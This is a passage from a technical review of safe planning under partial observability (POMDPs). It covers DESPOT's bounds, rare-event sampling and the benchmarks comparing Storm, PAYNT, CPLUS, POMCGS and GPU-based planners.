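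Ye and colleagues demonstrate the effect with an adventurer who can drive four cells to a treasure or stay put. Each move has a 50 per cent chance of wrecking the vehicle, so staying put is best. A noisy sensor reports the treasure's value at every step. The planner always stayed put when there were two possible values, but with 50 it chose to drive in about half of 1,000 trees. The 500 scenarios were then spread over 50 observations, and with only about ten for each, the planner could easily underestimate the danger. DESPOT counters this by subtracting a penalty for each decision node in a plan, which raised the average return in this example from −6.06 to the optimal value of 0.

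The gap between DESPOT's upper and lower bounds also gives a guarantee, but only for the sampled scenarios. If the gap shrinks to zero, the planner has found the best penalised plan for those scenarios, but that plan may still be poor for the POMDP. The confidence level applies to each search separately. If 100 searches each have an independent 5 per cent chance of violating the bound, the chance that all of them satisfy it is below 1 per cent. Lowering τ from 0.05 to 0.0005 restores 95 per cent confidence for the whole run. The bound depends on τ only through ln(4/τ), which rises only from 4.4 to 9.0.

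Lim and colleagues prove a more general result for weighted particles. They define a fully observable process whose states are collections of C particles, and show that its action values are close to those of the POMDP. The probability that this fails is at most proportional to Cᴰ × exp(−tC), where D is the planning depth and t depends on the rewards, the probabilities, the number of particles and the accuracy required. If t stayed at 0.01 and the depth were 10, this expression would be about 10²⁵ for 1,000 particles and about 0.0004 for 10,000. The first value is far above 1, so it places no limit on a probability.

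The expression doesn't directly involve the number of states or observations, but it gets worse if the particles tend to land where the actual observations are unlikely. In practice, any sampling planner for fully observable problems can run on these particle collections and keep its guarantees.

### Deterministic bounds at any time

Barenboim and Indelman (2025), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, derive bounds that involve no confidence level. Their program records the exact probability of each sequence of states, actions and observations that it simulates. It assigns all other sequences the best possible return for the upper bound and the worst possible return for the lower bound.

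Suppose returns lie between −5 and 5, and the simulated sequences for a plan have a total probability of 0.9 and contribute 2.7 to its expected return. The remaining 0.1 contributes between −0.5 and 0.5, so the plan's value lies between 2.2 and 3.2. If the upper bound for a different first action is 2.0, that action can't be optimal and the program can discard it. Once only one action remains, that action is optimal and the search can stop early, whereas POMCP and DESPOT have no such rule.

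The method adds little computation per node, but it needs exact probabilities for the starting state, the transitions and the observations. It also assumes finitely many states, observations and steps, although an extra term can account for discounted rewards after the last step.

The harder requirement is that the simulations cover enough of the probability to narrow the interval. If each of 15 steps has ten equally likely outcomes, a plan has 10¹⁵ possible sequences. A million simulations cover at most a billionth of the probability, which leaves the interval almost as wide as it was at the start. In Barenboim and Indelman's experiments, choosing actions by these bounds improved the average reward on several small problems. It did not improve the reward on Laser Tag, the largest problem in their short-horizon tests, and plain POMCP did better on one navigation task.

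The theorem about reward also gives a safety bound if entering a bad state gives a reward of -1, everything else gives 0 and there is no discounting. The probability of staying safe for H steps is then at least the total probability of the safe sequences that the program has simulated. For the four-node grid controller and ten steps, 128 sequences begin with three successful moves. All of them are safe, so simulating them guarantees a safety probability of at least 0.729. To guarantee 0.99 for a plan, a program has to simulate safe sequences with a total probability of at least 0.99.

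The guarantee covers only H steps and assumes that the machine follows the plan. It doesn't ensure that replanning will find another acceptable plan.

### Events too rare to sample

An event with probability 0.001 has a probability of 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent, of never appearing in 500 independent samples. Seeing it at least once with 99 per cent probability takes about 4,600 samples. Estimating its probability to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 100,000.

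Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 12 but has a 0.001 probability of a crash, which subtracts 10,000. Its true average reward is about 2, while a detour always earns 10. A planner that simulates the shortcut 500 times has a 61 per cent chance of sampling no crash, in which case it estimates the shortcut's value at 12 and takes it. A single sampled crash lowers the estimate to about −8, and the planner takes the detour. A machine that faces this choice 1,000 times, with fresh samples each time, takes the shortcut about 600 times and has a 45 per cent chance of crashing at least once.

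Fast simulation can solve this particular problem. POMCP concentrates its simulations on actions that look good, so it keeps simulating a dangerous shortcut until a crash appears. If a crash has probability 0.001, POMCP is almost certain to see one within 100,000 simulations of the shortcut. But if the probability is one in ten million, it would need about 46 million simulations for a 99% chance of seeing one.

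Events deeper in the tree are also harder to find, because the samples split among the observations. If 500 scenarios spread evenly over ten observations, each branch has 50, and the chance of missing the event of probability 0.001 in a given branch rises to 95 per cent. More simulations don't help if the danger lies in the current state and none of the particles represents it, because every simulation starts from one of those particles.

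### Importance sampling

A planner can sample dangerous events more often than they really occur and correct for this afterwards. If an event has probability p in the model and the planner samples it with probability q, the planner multiplies the result by p ÷ q. The average is still correct, and a good choice of q makes it much less noisy. *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) adds this method to DESPOT.

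Their simplest test has two doors. A tiger is behind the right door with probability 0.01 and otherwise behind the left. The reward for opening the tiger's door is −100 if it is on the left and −10,000 if it is on the right, while the reward for opening the other door is 10. Listening has a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time.

Luo and colleagues prove that, for estimating a given policy's value, it is best to sample each starting state in proportion to its probability times √(mean² + variance), where the mean and variance are of the return from that state. The square root is about 5 when the tiger is on the left and about 756 when it is on the right. Multiplying by the states' probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, gives about 5.1 and 7.6, so the planner samples the state with the tiger on the right 60 per cent of the time.

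With ordinary sampling, 32 scenarios miss the right-hand tiger 72 per cent of the time. With the new distribution, they almost never miss it, and 32 were enough for near-optimal decisions. Ordinary DESPOT didn't reach that level even with 500 scenarios. A sample of that size would nearly always include the right-hand tiger, but only about five times, which gives a rough estimate. Chance variation in that count alone shifts the estimated loss from opening the right-hand door by about 45, while the possible gain is only 10.

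Importance sampling also reduced collisions in a simplified aircraft task and mine explosions in a task with about 10⁴⁹ states. It made little difference in RockSample, which has no rare disasters.

Importance sampling doesn't strengthen the theoretical guarantee, however. Luo and colleagues' version of the DESPOT bound multiplies the error term by the largest possible weight, which is the largest single-step ratio p ÷ q, raised to the power D. That ratio is at least 1 because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. If it is 1.1 and the depth is 90, the error term grows by a factor of about 5,300. The evidence that importance sampling makes planning safer therefore comes from experiments.

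The method also depends on knowing where the danger is. Luo and colleagues learned the sampling distribution for each task from 50,000 offline simulations with ordinary DESPOT, using hand-chosen features such as the distance to the nearest mine. If a disaster occurs in one run out of 100,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that it will not appear in 50,000 runs, the same as the chance of missing the 0.001 event with 500 samples. An engineer who already knows about the hazard can make the simulator produce it more often, but no sampling method can find a hazard that the model leaves out.

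### Safety as discounted reward

Before POMCP or DESPOT can pursue threshold safety, someone has to express it as a reward. In the translation that Chakraborty and colleagues use, a run that has paid the penalty of −1 for a bad state moves to an extra state where nothing more happens, so it pays at most once. Let pₜ be the probability that a policy first enters a bad state at step t. Then:

safety probability = 1 − Σₜ pₜ

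1 + expected discounted reward = 1 − Σₜ γᵗ pₜ

The second quantity, the planner's score, exceeds the true safety probability by Σₜ (1 − γᵗ) pₜ. The score therefore never underestimates safety, and the error is largest for distant crashes. With a discount factor of 0.95, a policy with a 1 per cent chance of crashing at step 50 scores 0.9992 instead of 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.999, it scores 0.9905. For any fixed policy, the error approaches zero as γ approaches 1, because every factor 1 − γᵗ approaches zero and the probabilities pₜ sum to at most 1.

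With a fixed discount factor γ, the planner can prefer a much more dangerous policy. Suppose one route has a 5 per cent risk of an immediate crash and is safe afterwards, while another is safe for 100 steps and then always ends in a crash. At γ = 0.95, the first route scores 0.95 and the second 0.994, so the planner chooses the route that always crashes. It prefers the first route only if γ is above about 0.97.

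Chakraborty and colleagues also state a stronger result, that one discount factor keeps the gap small for every policy, but this can't be right as written. If a machine can wait safely for any length of time and then drive off a cliff, a long enough wait brings the score as close to 1 as desired at any discount factor below 1, even though the safety probability is zero. Their verified controllers don't depend on this result because the model checker computes the undiscounted probability, but an online planner that acts directly on the score has no such check.

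Planning takes more computation when the discount factor is higher. At 0.95, the weight of future events falls to 1 per cent after about 90 steps. Silver and Veness end their simulations at that point, and Ye and colleagues limit the depth of their trees to it. At 0.999, the same fall takes about 4,600 steps, so each simulation can be about fifty times as long. The planner can then run far fewer simulations in the same time per decision, which makes it more likely to miss rare events.

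## Benchmark experiments: searching for verified controllers

Because threshold safety is undecidable, no tool is guaranteed to find a verified controller for every model. Chakraborty and colleagues compared three tools that search for such controllers. Storm, a model checker, can also compute policies by exploring beliefs. PAYNT searches through controllers with increasing amounts of memory. Their own tool, CPLUS, learns a controller by querying DESPOT for actions, then checks the controller with Storm.

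### Storm: exploring beliefs up to a cutoff

Storm treats each belief as a state of a new process. The machine always knows its own belief, so this process has no hidden states, and standard algorithms could solve it if the number of beliefs were finite. Usually it isn't. The method of Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, is to build only part of the process. The program starts from the initial belief, adds every belief that an action and an observation can lead to, and stops at some limit. From each belief b at the edge, it assumes that the machine follows a simple fixed policy from then on:

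cut-off value of b = Σₛ b(s) U(s)

Here U(s) is the value of the fixed policy from state s. The program has to compute this value only once. In the four-by-three grid, for example, if exploration stops after three moves to the right and the fixed policy is node 3 of the four-node controller, the cut-off value is at least 0.729.

The result is a lower bound on the best possible value, because the machine could follow the explored plan and then switch to the fixed policy. How close the bound is to the optimum depends on that policy. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the best plan always repeats one action and reaches its target in 4 steps on average. Storm explored 1,000 beliefs, but its plan still took about 4.1 steps because the fixed policy chose actions at random. The paper also shows how to turn Storm's result into a finite-state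 controller, with one node for each explored belief plus the nodes of the fixed policy. This controller can have thousands or millions of nodes.

### PAYNT: searching controllers of growing size

PAYNT starts with controllers that have a single node and adds memory if these aren't good enough. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* that it discards a whole group of controllers at once if even a relaxed version of the problem gives too low a value. The tool of Heck and colleagues also does this. In PAYNT's relaxed version, the machine may choose different actions in states that look the same.

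If the value is high enough, PAYNT looks for observations where the relaxed policy relied on hidden information. In one of their mazes, the best action is "right" in one cell and "left" in another, although the sensor gives the same reading in both. PAYNT then splits the group into controllers that go right on this reading, controllers that go left and controllers that do something else, and examines each part separately. When a single controller fails, PAYNT can also find a part of its tables that is enough to cause the failure and discard every candidate that shares this part. Heck and colleagues point out that this second technique often takes a lot of computation.

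These shortcuts save a lot of work. In an example from *Search and Explore*, PAYNT covered about 20 billion candidates with 545 calls to the model checker. It found the best three-node controller after 105 calls and used the other 440 to prove that none is better. However, the number of candidates grows so fast with the controller's memory that the shortcuts are eventually not enough.

### CPLUS: learning from a planner's answers

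CPLUS adapts L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a finite automaton by asking questions about it. It works like this:

1. CPLUS gives DESPOT a history of observations and actions and asks for the next action. It stores the answer, so that the same history always gets the same action. If the history can't occur in the model, it records "don't care" instead.
2. It arranges the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for the observations so far, each column for a possible continuation, and each entry lists the actions DESPOT would take during that continuation.
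3. Histories with identical rows become a single memory node. If extending a history by one observation produces a new kind of row, CPLUS adds it as another node. When this no longer happens, the table defines a candidate controller.
4. Storm computes the candidate's safety probability. If it exceeds the threshold, CPLUS returns the controller and stops.
5. Otherwise, Storm produces a counterexample. It lists paths that end in a bad state, most probable first, until their total probability is too high for the threshold.
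6. CPLUS compares the candidate's actions along these paths with DESPOT's. If it finds a difference, it adds a column that separates the histories it had wrongly merged, and returns to step 2. If it finds none, it reports failure.

Step 6 works because if DESPOT's policy meets the threshold, it must take a different action from the candidate somewhere on the listed paths. If it took the same actions along all of them, it would be just as likely to end up in a bad state on those paths, and so would miss the threshold too.

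Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on the grid with a threshold of 0.7. The first observation must be gray, and DESPOT selects the action "right". The first candidate therefore has one node and moves right on every gray reading. Storm rejects it because the robot has a probability of about 0.66 of driving off the grid within four moves, and the threshold allows less than 0.3.

CPLUS then adds a column for three gray readings in a row. DESPOT's answers now differ from row to row:

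| Gray readings so far | Actions on the next three gray readings |
|---|---|
| none | right, right, right |
| one | right, right, up |
| two | right, up, up |
| three | up, up, up |

The four different rows become the four nodes of the controller described in the first section. Storm computes a safety probability of 0.729, above the 0.7 threshold, and the run ends after two candidates. If the threshold had been 0.75, this controller would have failed. If DESPOT had then chosen all the same actions as the controller, CPLUS would have reported failure, although a different policy might have met the threshold.

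Chakraborty and colleagues prove that CPLUS finds a controller if DESPOT's answers follow a finite-memory policy that exceeds the threshold by some margin and the discount factor is close enough to 1. CPLUS may also stop earlier because it accepts any candidate that passes the check, so the finished controller can choose different actions from DESPOT.

An earlier paper, *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty et al., 2024), used a similar learning algorithm to compress a policy that Storm had already computed. Storm's policy is unreliable beyond its cutoff, so the method discards that part and fills the gaps with simple rules, such as copying what the learned controller does elsewhere. This often made the policy better as well as smaller. CPLUS can start without a finished policy, and it uses the model checker to decide when to stop.

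### How the tools were compared

Chakraborty and colleagues gave each tool 600 seconds per problem and allowed Storm to spend 60 of them exploring beliefs. CPLUS and PAYNT had to find a controller above a given threshold. Storm can't target a threshold in this way, so Chakraborty and colleagues reported the best value it reached.

The problems came from four families. In the random grids, a robot starts in an unknown safe cell, can't tell safe cells apart and must avoid holes, which make up 10 per cent of the cells. There were five grids of each size. In the hallways, a robot must reach a target without knowing where it started, or by counting its steps. In the card games, a player draws cards from a deck and must guess which card is missing or duplicated. The last family consists of reach-avoid tasks such as Refuel, in which a rover must cross a grid without hitting obstacles or running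 out of energy.

The table shows a selection of the results, with CPLUS using DESPOT. The grid times are averages.

| Problem | Threshold | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grids | 0.5 | 5 of 5, 4.8 s | 5 of 5, 0.004 s | 0 (227 s) |
| 20 × 20 grids | 0.5 | none of 5 | 4 of 5, 0.01 s | 0 (337 s) |
| hallway | 0.99 | 25 nodes, 78 s | 5 nodes, 1.4 s | 1.00 (0.01 s) |
| hallway-simple-50 | 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 s | none | 1.00 (1 s) |
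| cards-removed-5 | 0.5 | 118 nodes, 45 s | none | 0.85 (8 s) |
| cards-added-5 | 0.5 | none | none | 0.51 (93 s) |
| Refuel | 0.5 | 3 nodes, 5 s | 1 node, 0.07 s | 0.72 (289 s) |

### Why Storm fails on grids and succeeds in hallways

Storm explored about 18 million beliefs on the 5 × 5 grids, and its value was still 0. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that it had no safe policy to follow beyond the cutoff. This is a serious problem when the robot must stay safe indefinitely. Unless the robot can keep circulating among the explored beliefs, it eventually leaves them, and its safety then depends on the fixed policy used beyond the cutoff. If that policy moves at random, for example, the robot is certain to fall into a hole eventually, so the cutoff value is 0.

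In a hallway without traps, a robot that moves at random is certain to reach the target eventually. Storm needed only three beliefs to get a value of 1.00 in two of the three hallways. Its hallway policies were randomised and had no deadline. CPLUS cannot handle reachability without a time limit, so it had to find controllers that reach the target within 100 steps. The times of 139 seconds and one second on hallway-simple-50 are therefore for tasks of different difficulty.

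### Why PAYNT is fast on grids and fails at counting

PAYNT's solutions to the random grids have a single node. Since the robot can't tell safe cells apart, each controller always moves it in one direction, and the robot can stay safe only if the edge of the grid stops it. If every cell ahead has a 10 per cent chance of being a hole, the average probability of a clear path is about 82 per cent on a 5 × 5 grid and 44 per cent on a 20 × 20 grid. PAYNT can pick the best of four directions, so its controller's probability of staying safe can still exceed 0.5 on many of the larger grids. The search takes milliseconds because there are so few candidates.

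Hallway-simple-50 is the counting task described earlier, in which the robot has to go right 50 times and then down. With four actions and four observations, there are about 10²⁶ controllers with five nodes and about 10⁴⁹³ with 53 nodes. PAYNT can discard many controllers at once, but it didn't reach a large enough one in 600 seconds. CPLUS found the 53-node controller with its second candidate, without searching through all the possibilities, because DESPOT's answers already contained the counting pattern.

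### Why CPLUS fails

CPLUS met the 0.5 threshold on all five of the 5 × 5 grids, but on only two of the 10 × 10 grids, one of the 15 × 15 grids and none of the 20 × 20 grids. At a threshold of 0.2, it succeeded on all 20 grids. Chakraborty and colleagues don't give a specific reason for the decline at 0.5. A likely cause is that DESPOT's policy wasn't safe enough. Discounting reduces the weight of distant dangers in DESPOT's planning, and larger grids have more distant holes. Every success on the grids came from the first candidate, so refinement never turned a failure into a success.

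Large numbers of observations cause a different problem. For every node, CPLUS considers every possible next observation, and the table has at least one column per observation, so the work grows at least with the square of the number of observations. On cards-added-4, which has 12 observations, CPLUS needed 356 nodes and thus a table with more than 50,000 entries, though some belong to impossible histories. The search took nine candidates and 225 seconds.

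Cards-added-5 has 14 observations and needs still more memory, since the player has to track how often each card has appeared. Storm's value of 0.51 also suggests that the threshold of 0.5 leaves little room for mistakes. PAYNT had already failed on the four-card version. Storm could solve the five-card version because the player has to guess within ten steps, which keeps the number of beliefs finite. Storm explored 19,603 of them.

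CPLUS often did better when it queried a policy from Storm instead of DESPOT. On hallway-simple-50, it found a controller of the same size in 23 seconds instead of 139. The difference was larger in a card game with five cards, one of them missing, where the player has no fixed deadline but may be forced to guess at any step. At a threshold of 0.5, CPLUS needed 337 nodes and 545 seconds with DESPOT but only 31 nodes and 8 seconds with Storm. DESPOT relies on random samples, so it may choose different actions after two histories that lead to the same belief. CPLUS would then treat the histories as different situations and add unnecessary nodes.

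### "No controller exists" and "none was found"

When any of these tools fails to find a suitable controller, that is usually weak evidence that none exists. If CPLUS fails, it means only that DESPOT's policy wasn't good enough. Even a completed PAYNT search covers only controllers up to a certain size, and Storm's value is only a lower bound.

To prove that no controller exists, a tool has to compute an upper bound on what any policy can achieve. According to the research overview *Analysis for POMDPs*, this requires analysing the infinite set of beliefs, which Storm can do with a separate approximation method. Bork and colleagues (2022) report both upper and lower bounds for several models. For one version of Refuel, the best probability of success lies between 0.67 and 0.69, so a threshold of 0.65 is achievable, 0.7 is impossible, and 0.68 remains undecided. For a drone task, the bounds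 are 0.79 and 0.94, so a much wider range of thresholds remains undecided.

Chakraborty and colleagues don't report upper bounds, but for most of the failures in the table, another tool met the threshold, so a solution existed. On one of the 20 × 20 grids, all three tools failed at 0.5, so we don't know whether a solution exists there.

Their appendix includes two card games without a fixed deadline, one with a card missing from a deck of eight and one with a card duplicated in a deck of six. At a threshold of 0.5, Storm's value was 0.40 in both, and neither CPLUS nor PAYNT found a controller. With a missing card, the belief depends only on which cards have appeared, so the number of beliefs is finite. Storm stopped after 2,299 beliefs and 18 seconds, well before its exploration limit, which suggests that it had explored them all. If so, 0.40 is the optimum and no controller can reach 0.5.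 With a duplicated card, however, the belief depends on how many times each card has appeared, and these counts can grow without limit. Storm explored 9.5 million beliefs without covering them all, so a better policy may exist.

### The case for using several tools

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that no tool is best on all problems, and recommend running several as a portfolio. The results support this for Storm and PAYNT, which fail on different problems. The case for adding CPLUS is weaker if the only aim is to meet the threshold, because in every reported case where CPLUS met a threshold, Storm or PAYNT met it too, usually much faster.

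CPLUS can find a controller small enough to store and inspect when PAYNT can't find one. In the game with a duplicated card in a deck of eight and no fixed deadline, CPLUS took 149 seconds to find a 68-node controller that met a threshold of 0.2. PAYNT found none, and Storm explored 9.2 million beliefs to reach a value of 0.25. A controller with one node for each of those beliefs would have more than 100,000 times as many nodes as the one from CPLUS. In hallway-simple-50, CPLUS also had to meet a deadline that didn't apply to Storm's policy.

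Tools can also exchange results while they search. In *Search and Explore*, Andriushchenko and colleagues combine Storm and PAYNT in a program called SAYNT. Storm uses PAYNT's controllers as the fixed policies beyond its cutoff, and PAYNT uses Storm's policies to choose which actions to try first. On a problem designed to be hard for both, the aim was to reach a target in as few steps as possible. Storm's policy took 18,870 steps on average and PAYNT's took 8,223. Using PAYNT's controller at the cutoff reduced Storm's average to 6,471, and SAYNT found the optimum of 4,805. This exchange might also help with the random grids, where PAYNT finds safe one-node controllers in milliseconds and Storm fails because it has no safe policy at the cutoff. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't include SAYNT in their comparison.

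Their models have at most about 400 states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests a different approach on much larger models. Its tool, Lexpop, trains a neural network in simulation, extracts a small controller that imitates the network, and uses Storm to compute that controller's exact value. On a drone task with 520,000 states, Lexpop's three-node controllers typically reached the goal with probability 0.58, compared with 0.40 for SAYNT's controller after 30 minutes. SAYNT had hardly improved on its initial memoryless policy because there were too many beliefs and controllers to explore. SAYNT did better on a rock-sampling task with 11,000 states, scoring −36.9 to Lexpop's −48.7. These experiments maximised a probability or a reward and set no safety threshold. They still show that model checking a controller can remain practical when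 searching for one by other methods becomes too slow.

### The claimed advantages over running DESPOT online

Chakraborty and colleagues claim that CPLUS has two advantages over using DESPOT directly as an online planner: it avoids failures during execution, and its controller is verified and takes constant time per step. The second advantage follows from how the controller works, so it doesn't need an experiment.

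The experiments measure only the search for controllers, so they don't show how much CPLUS improves on DESPOT in practice. Neither the main results nor the appendix includes how long DESPOT takes per decision when it runs online, how often it fails or how safe its decisions are.

The claim about failures during execution also needs qualification, because DESPOT maximises expected reward and always has a default policy, so it returns an action even if no policy can meet the threshold. It may therefore take an action that is too risky without giving any warning. CPLUS does give a warning, but it may leave the engineer without a controller, as on the 20 × 20 grids at a threshold of 0.5. DESPOT would still have chosen actions there, but nobody measured whether they would have kept the robot safe more than half the time.

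On hallway-simple-50, replacing DESPOT with Storm's policy cut the running time from 139 seconds to 23. CPLUS tried two candidates and ended with 53 nodes in both cases, which suggests that most of the time went into computing DESPOT's answers. Chakraborty and colleagues don't report how many times CPLUS queried DESPOT, so we can't calculate the time per decision. If it was a tenth of a second, DESPOT would be fast enough for many robots.

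A direct test would be to run DESPOT online on the same problems and record the time for each decision and the outcome of each run. The threshold on the hallways is 0.99, so 299 runs without a failure would be enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that DESPOT meets it too.

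## Benchmark experiments: reward, decision time and energy

In July 2025, You et al. tested precomputed policies and online planners, including DESPOT, on a shared set of problems. They measured average discounted reward. Their results show how much reward, if any, a machine loses by following a precomputed controller instead of planning before every action, but not how often either approach would enter a bad state.

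### How POMCGS folds a tree into a controller

POMCP gives every history its own node, whereas You and colleagues' algorithm, POMCGS, lets histories share a node if they lead to similar beliefs. It works like this:

1. POMCGS solves an easier version of the problem in which the machine can see the state. This gives an optimistic first estimate of the value of any belief.
2. It creates a node for the initial belief and runs simulations from there, choosing actions with the same upper-confidence formula as POMCP.
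3. When it first tries an action in a node, it simulates that action 5,000 or 10,000 times from the node's belief. It groups the resulting states by observation, which gives one new belief per observation.
4. For each new belief, it looks for an existing node with a similar belief and links to it. If there is none, it adds a new node.
5. When its upper and lower estimates of the controller's value are close enough, or time runs out, it removes the nodes that the machine can't reach and returns the rest.

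Links can lead back to earlier nodes, so a controller with finitely many nodes can run for any length of time.

POMCGS compares two beliefs by adding up the absolute differences between their state probabilities. You et al. merged beliefs if the total was at most 0.1 on smaller problems and 0.3 on larger ones. With two states, a limit of 0.1 merges a 50–50 belief with a 45–55 belief. A limit of 0.3 can merge a belief that gives a dangerous state a 15 per cent probability with one that rules it out, and the controller then takes the same action in both cases. This may reduce average reward only slightly, but it could easily violate a 99 per cent safety requirement.

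The finished controller may also contain nodes that the search created but never explored. If the machine reaches one, from then on it repeats the action with the best worst-case reward. You et al. suggest that a machine with enough computing power could start an online planner at that point instead. They leave open whether POMCGS converges to an optimal controller.

### Hours of preparation against seconds per step

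The offline algorithms had one to six hours per problem, and the online planners had three seconds per step. The table compares POMCGS with the best online planner on five of the seven problems. The ± values are standard errors.

| Problem | Preparation | POMCGS | Best online planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample(15,15) | 6 hours | 16.28 ± 1.44 | 18.32 ± 0.29 (DESPOT) |
| Light Dark | 1 hour | 3.74 ± 0.06 | 3.76 ± 0.10 (AdaOPS) |
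| Bumper Roomba | 3 hours | 0.31 ± 0.18 | −0.41 ± 0.15 (POMCPOW) |
| Lidar Roomba | 3 hours | 0.79 ± 0.12 | 0.73 ± 0.10 (POMCPOW) |
| Laser Tag | 3 hours | −19.42 ± 0.15 | −8.82 ± 0.21 (AdaOPS) |

RockSample(15,15) has a 15 × 15 grid, 15 rocks and about 7.4 million states. SARSOP, a leading offline solver, couldn't run on it because the model was too large to generate and store. POMCGS scored 11 per cent less than DESPOT on this problem, but the difference is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. On the two smaller RockSample problems, where SARSOP could run, POMCGS scored 21.13 and 19.24, while SARSOP scored 21.45 and 21.56.

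In Light Dark, a robot moves along a line towards a target, and its position readings are accurate only in a lit area. POMCGS tied with AdaOPS, an online planner that merges similar beliefs at the same depth of its tree. DESPOT, another online planner, scored only 2.66, so the choice of online planner mattered much more here than whether planning was online or offline.

In the Roomba problems, a cleaning robot must work out where it is and drive to a target. With the bumper sensor, which only detects collisions, the POMCGS controller drove to the wrong target less often than POMCPOW, a version of POMCP for continuous problems. This is weak evidence for controllers in general, because POMCPOW was the only online planner in this test and You et al. couldn't find settings that made it do as well.

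POMCGS did worst on Laser Tag, in which a robot has to catch a moving target without knowing its own position or the target's. After three hours, POMCGS still had no complete policy for catching the target. The problem has only 5,830 states, but the robot's laser measures distances in eight directions, which gives about 1.5 million possible observations. An online planner can work with the reading it receives, whereas a controller needs a next node for every possible reading. POMCGS sorts the readings into a few clusters, five in the standard setting for large problems, which convey at most 2.3 bits per step. You et al. suspect that clustering in eight dimensions loses relevant differences between readings, and that merging nodes hides the small gains in knowledge that the robot needs to build on.

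Large numbers of observations were also a problem for CPLUS. The number of states seems to matter less for methods that learn from simulations, as RockSample(15,15) shows.

You et al. estimated each controller's value from 100,000 simulations but did not verify the controllers. POMCGS needs only a simulator, whereas a model checker needs the model's probabilities. On RockSample(15,15), a controller with 100 nodes would give a Markov chain of up to 737 million state-node pairs. A statistical test would be much easier. If 100,000 independent simulations produced no crashes, the crash probability per run would be below 0.003 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. You et al. recorded rewards in their simulations, so their results do not include such a bound.

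### How many decisions repay six hours

The six hours of preparation for RockSample(15,15) took as long as 7,200 online decisions at three seconds each. The break-even point is 1,200 decisions for the problems with one hour of preparation and 3,600 for those with three hours.

At 90 decisions per mission, a single rover needs 80 missions to reach the 7,200 decisions at which the precomputed controller and online planning have used the same computing time. For one mission, planning online would take far less computing time. A fleet of 1,000 identical rovers can share one controller, so it reaches that point after about seven decisions per rover. If the engineers change the model, they have to compute a new controller and the count of decisions starts again.

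This calculation gives a second of preparation the same weight as a second of waiting during execution, but the two rarely matter equally. A computer can prepare a controller overnight with little inconvenience to anyone, while a car in traffic can't wait three seconds for its next action. Three seconds was also a limit that You and colleagues chose, and newer planners need much less time.

### Planning on a graphics processor

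In most tree searches, each simulation uses the results of earlier ones to choose its actions, so simulations that run in parallel have to wait for one another. Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, avoid this by drawing each action at random:

probability of action a at belief b = exp(η Ψ(b, a)) ÷ Σₐ′ exp(η Ψ(b, a′))

Here Ψ(b, a) is a score that rises when an action does well, and η sets how strongly the planner, VOPP, favours high scores. With η = 2, the value used in the benchmark comparison, VOPP draws the better of two actions 88 per cent of the time if its score is one point higher. VOPP advances up to 60,000 simulations in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). It then works up the tree from the bottom, updating all the scores at each depth at once.

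Hoerger and colleagues tested it on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 3500 Ada GPU. In one task, two rovers share a 20 × 20 grid with 20 rocks and have 625 joint actions. The table shows average rewards over 200 runs for different planning times per step. HyP-DESPOT, a parallel version of DESPOT, used both the GPU and the CPU, while DESPOT and POMCP used only the CPU.

| Planner | 0.01 s | 0.05 s | 0.1 s | 1 s |
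|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 31.1 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 14.3 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 47.9 |
| DESPOT | 10.4 | 17.8 | 19.1 | 20.9 |
| POMCP | −588.3 | −9.7 | −5.9 | 6.7 |

VOPP did about as well in 0.05 seconds as HyP-DESPOT did in one second, which is the basis for the claim that VOPP is at least 20 times as efficient. Hoerger and colleagues also gave DESPOT ten seconds per step, and it averaged 27.9 over 20 runs. VOPP scored higher with a thousandth of that time, although the confidence intervals overlap.

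VOPP needs a simulator that can process thousands of states at once. If actions or observations are continuous, designers must also choose a fixed set of samples in advance, which removes some of the flexibility that helped online planners on Laser Tag.

Another of their experiments shows why success and safety should be measured separately. A robot had to cross a hall with 300 people, some of whom moved towards it out of curiosity. With up to one second of planning per step, it reached the other side in all 250 runs. But when everyone was curious, it bumped into people 0.8 times per run on average, even though each bump had a penalty of 200.

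### Planning in 14 milliseconds on an ordinary processor

*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) achieved even shorter planning times in simulated driving without a GPU. Its planner samples 64 scenarios, each of which fixes the future paths of all other road users. It uses the QMDP approximation, which assumes that the car will know the true scenario after its first action. This makes the 64 searches independent, so the planner can divide them among eight processor threads. Each thread handles eight scenarios with the same instructions.

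The car chooses among nine two-second manoeuvres, and the new planner looks eight seconds ahead. On an Intel Xeon Gold 6530 server processor, the new planner took 14 milliseconds to plan. HyP-DESPOT took 259 milliseconds and Hi-Drive, which doesn't run in parallel, took 503. On 272 hard traffic scenes with reactive road users, the new planner had a driving score of 84.23, compared with 82.83 for HyP-DESPOT and 83.07 for Hi-Drive.

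Jin and colleagues also report a speed-up of 227 to 1,073 times over Hi-Drive in the number of tree branches built per millisecond, but the time per decision fell by a factor of 36. The 14 milliseconds exclude perception and the software that predicts the paths of other road users. With prediction, the total is 65 milliseconds, during which a car at 54 kilometres per hour travels about a metre. At the same speed, it travels 7.5 metres during Hi-Drive's planning alone.

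Jin and colleagues acknowledge that QMDP neglects information gathering, but argue that this matters little in driving because the prediction software fixes the possible paths before planning starts. However, with fixed paths, the search can't account for another driver braking in response to the car's next move.

The safety results are mixed. In hard scenes that replay recorded traffic, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions was 96.76 out of 100, slightly better than HyP-DESPOT's 96.32. The score for staying in the drivable area was slightly worse, at 98.16 against 98.90. A collision score below 100 means the car still caused some collisions, so these results fall well short of a safety guarantee.

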